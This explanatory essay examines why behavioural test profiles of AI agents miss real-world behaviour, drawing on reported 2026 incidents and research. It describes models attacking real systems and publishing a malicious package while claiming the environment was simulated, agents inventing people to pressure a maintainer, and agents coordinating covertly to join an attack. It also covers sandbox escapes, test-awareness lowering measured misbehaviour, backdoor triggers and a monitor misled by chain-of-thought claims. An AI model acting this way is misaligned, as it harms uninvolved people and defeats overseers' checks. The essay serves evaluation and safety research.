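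An AI evaluator who knew which features of a situation matter could run far fewer tests. The firm would need about 30,000 randomly chosen tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing B act on its rule. Suppose the evaluator knew that only 20 yes-or-no features could affect how an assistant handles payments, including whether the bank details are new and whether the manager is away. Eight well-designed tasks would be enough to cover every combination of answers for any two features. At least one of those tasks would have new bank details and an absent manager, and B would almost certainly pay. The eight tasks could still miss a rule that depended on three features.

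No such list exists for language models. To extrapolate as engineers do, evaluators would need to know which features change the behaviour and whether it changes gradually or suddenly. For behaviour too dangerous to test, they would also need harmless tasks that vary the same features. And they would need to know that the system in use is the one they tested, with no new notes in its memory that alter how it acts.

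Whether the system is being tested is an especially hard feature to vary. If a system could always tell, the evaluator would never observe how it behaves when it knows that its actions are real. In the theorem's terms, P(z) would be 0 for every decision, and the condition for ruling out a decision would become 0 > 1. The evaluator could make tests harder to recognise, or study records of real use, but those records are available only after people start relying on the system.

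## How have systems behaved unlike their test results?

Some of the best evidence about how AI systems behave outside tests comes from tests that affected the outside world. In 2026, agents in cybersecurity exercises attacked companies and people unconnected to the exercises. Investigators replayed the recorded runs, changed one detail at a time and counted how often the agent still went ahead. Their results help show what a behavioural profile would have missed in each case. Sometimes nobody had measured the relevant tendency, and sometimes evaluators had measured it in conditions unlike those in which it mattered. Some behaviour may also have no fixed rate to measure.

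### When the system thinks it is in a test

If a system behaves well only when it recognises a test, its profile will look better than its behaviour in ordinary use. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) found that awareness of being tested made models less likely to act covertly, for example by withholding information the user needed. In one experimental training run, the measured rate of this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

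A rise of that size can improve a model's score without improving its behaviour. Suppose a model hides its mistakes in 10% of the tests that it believes are real work, and in none of the tests that it recognises. If it recognises 2% of the tests, the evaluator measures a rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate falls to 7.9%, although the model is as likely as before to hide a mistake from a customer. The evaluator could report the rate for unrecognised tests separately, but only if the model's writing shows when it has recognised a test.

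Anthropic's models have shown the opposite pattern, behaving worse when they state that the situation is a test. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that its surroundings were simulated.

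In Anthropic's simulated version of this exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In 76% of those harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as fake. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but described the people it met as bots or actors.

The models' belief that they were not on the real internet may have been more an excuse for their behaviour than its cause. Anthropic took the evidence that an internal research model had seen in another of the incidents and showed it, one piece at a time, to a separate copy of that model. The copy read 66% of the pieces as signs of the real internet, while the original had read only 31% that way during the task. In Mythos 5's own incident, the figure was 1%. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning.

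The research model did eventually recognise a real company and stop. Anthropic replayed the run from that point many times, with different changes to the record:

| Change to the record | Stopped within ten actions |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company replaced by a fictional one | 0% |
| Inserted thought that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Neutral inserted thought | 14% |
| Inserted thought that the situation is real | 100% |

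So the original stop was lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have had about a 90% chance of stopping within 400 actions. If the decisions depended on one another, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

Mythos 5 often continued attacks even when given clear evidence that the target was real. In July 2026 the model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI later gave it an edited summary of its work so far, which made clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the attack rate did not fall, and the model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out. In Anthropic's replays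 of the Python incident, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A profile therefore can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes a system look better than it is. An evaluator would need to measure harmful behaviour both when the system believes it is being tested and when it believes it is not, and to check whether the stated belief affects the action. Using a second model as the judge can make the problem worse. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the chain of thought, but about 1% when it could, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

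### When the system itself changes

A small amount of further training can make a profile obsolete. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, the broad change in behaviour that Wang and colleagues traced to features inside GPT-4o. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, first produced it by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, replicated the effect by fine-tuning models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical, financial and sporting advice.

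In these cases, the original profile of GPT-4o was accurate for the model before the further training, and repeating the tests afterwards would have revealed the change. But Betley and colleagues also trained a version to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers only when the marker was present, so an evaluator who didn't know about the marker would have given it a clean profile, as the firm did with assistant B.

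Anthropic has since found a similar effect in a model working as an agent. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that rewarded cheating, then placed it in a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic made the steps easy so that the result would reflect willingness more than skill. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's released models never did. The margin of error, from about 26% to 52%, suggests around 50 runs. If each released model had as many runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

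A choice in training may have contributed to the Mythos 5 incidents. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. It gave the first version some tasks that were impossible to complete properly and rewarded it for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the second version's training and discouraged that version from asking the user unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version more useful, and Anthropic released it.

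Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left those tasks out. In a later experiment, it scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in a dozen simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and a version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8. Anthropic had not been tracking this tendency closely before the incidents, so it may seem that adding a scale for it to the profile would have revealed the problem in advance.

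The biased reasoning score would have been a weak warning, though, because the older Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 had worse averages on the same scale, yet each took severely harmful actions in fewer than 40% of runs of the simulated exercise. Ranking the models by biased reasoning would not have identified Mythos 5 as the most dangerous.

### When the setting changes

In June 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. The corrected system card of 25 June put the alignment risk at "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). A month later, Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

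AISI had set seven models to work on two simulated networks. To find out the most that the models could do, it gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
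| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The software developer Simon Willison was not surprised that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Those conditions explain how the attacks could reach real people, but not why one model attacked real targets in 9 of 43 runs and another in 1 of 35 under much the same conditions. OpenAI adds that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. However, AISI had not told the agents to leave people on the internet alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules,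 although similar behaviour occurred in runs without this fault.

Impossible tasks also contributed to Anthropic's incidents. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally put its target out of reach, tried eight times to quit the exercise, and attacked an outside system after the quit command failed. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a working way to quit, the model gave up every time within four turns of losing its original target. Anthropic acknowledges that none of its pre-release tests had both no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the setting was real.

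Different models can respond to different details of a situation. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. It had identified the company as real but assumed that the organisers had permission. In replays from the original record, it acted against the company 69% of the time. Adding proof that the business was years old barely changed this rate (67%). A notice that access was forbidden cut it to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless page reads. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. An evaluator who had varied only how real the target looked would have concluded that the situation didn't affect this model's behaviour.

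Evaluators already had tools for finding such differences. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, April 2026) had measured how 12 features of a situation, six of them strategic, affect unsanctioned behaviour. The incidents suggest a few more features to vary, such as whether the task is possible and whether the agent can quit. Much of the failure therefore came from measuring behaviour in the wrong conditions.

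Two of Anthropic's later simulations show that a single score for recklessness would still not have been enough. One is the impossible capture-the-flag exercise. In the other, the model does ordinary programming work that it cannot finish without breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
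| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero. This is a rough estimate because it covers only eight models, and Anthropic warns that the order depends on details of the automated auditor, which tries to provoke bad behaviour. But a buyer would have learned little from Mythos 5.1's perfect record in the sandbox about how it behaves in the exercise.

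Tests and use also differ in duration. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before wider internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most worrying behaviour emerged only after the review, and that long runs with network access were hard to reproduce in such a short time.

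Two sets of tests can rank the same systems in opposite orders. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office and browsing tasks. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. But in September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unrequested attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The rates were 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attacks were simulated, with OpenAI's cyber filters off.

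Both results can be right. If the situation that AISI simulated arose once in 10,000 tasks, Astra would carry out about three such attacks in 100,000 tasks and Sol fewer than one. If Sol's flags came from the same number of tasks as Astra's, OpenAI's rates would imply about 63 other serious problems for Astra and 135 for Sol. Astra would then cause about half as many serious problems overall, but nearly five times as many of what may be the worst kind. Part of the gap in attacks could reflect skill, since a less capable model may start attacks that it can't finish. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

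### When other agents take part

An agent's surroundings may include other agents, whose behaviour can change in response to its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

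Recording this as a 58% propensity to join attacks would be a mistake, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent on its own starts an attack once in 1,000 runs, but joins 60% of the time if it reads that another agent has started one. In a group of 1,200, there is a 30% chance that nobody starts, so nobody joins. Otherwise about 720 agents take part. Average participation over many groups is about 42%, which describes neither outcome. Tests of single agents would give 0.1%, which is correct for an agent working alone but useless for predicting the group's behaviour.

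An evaluator could measure both numbers in this example by showing an agent messages from others. Predicting the outcome is harder because those messages depend on what the other agents have done, which depends on what they have read. The evaluator therefore has to model or run the whole group. The 1,200 agents in July are also only one observation of a group, so they provide little evidence about how often such a group would attack.

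AISI's runs influenced one another as well. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The nine Mythos 5 runs in the table are therefore not independent. In Anthropic's four incidents, no model tried to coordinate with other agents. An evaluator who had studied only those incidents might have recorded a low propensity to coordinate, even though the agents had been working in isolation.

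A measurement can also become outdated when the parties a system deals with change. For example, a firm's assistant might grant 80% of suppliers' requests for early payment that sound urgent and 5% of those that don't. When the suppliers' staff write the requests, one in ten sounds urgent, so the assistant grants 12.5% overall. The suppliers then start using agents of their own, which learn that urgent wording works and use it in nine requests out of ten. The assistant now grants 72.5% of requests, although the assistant itself has not changed.

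A profile that recorded the two rates separately would still be accurate here, and the firm could update its forecast once it noticed the new mix of requests. But if the suppliers' agents invented a kind of appeal that nobody had tested, the firm would have no rate to use. If the assistant kept notes on earlier negotiations, its two original rates could also change. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared platforms and from open networks, where an agent may meet unknown counterparties. The firm can rerun its tests whenever another agent changes only if it governs every agent.

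### What the tests did anticipate

Some measurements did carry over. In Zhao and colleagues' study of agents' traits, the two traits based on actions stayed almost the same whichever kind of task the researchers left out. Mythos 5's behaviour was also fairly consistent once evaluators knew what to look for. It did worst of Anthropic's models in the simulated exercise, and Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. However, these replays began partway through Mythos 5's own run, so the other models were continuing work they had not begun.

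Severe failures also seem to have been rare. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This does not establish a failure rate, because most of those runs may never have offered an opportunity to attack anything real. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* raises the related criticism that researchers often find alarming behaviour by deliberately searching for it. The 82% for Mythos 5 calls for the same caution, since nobody knows how often impossible tasks with unclear permissions arise in ordinary use.

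Some tests had revealed the tendency in advance. Anthropic had already described milder forms of both biased reasoning and recklessness, such as Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials. On 21 July, four days before the first of the unsanctioned actions in its own incident, AISI published a study of cheating in its cybersecurity tests. The study counted as cheating any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model took to achieve its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests.

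AISI therefore knew that agents would sometimes break the rules, but it did not expect them to deceive strangers on the internet. A cheating rate counts a forbidden shortcut inside the exercise the same as an attack on someone outside it. To anticipate the incident, AISI would have needed to measure how serious an agent's violations become when permitted methods fail, as well as how often it breaks a rule.
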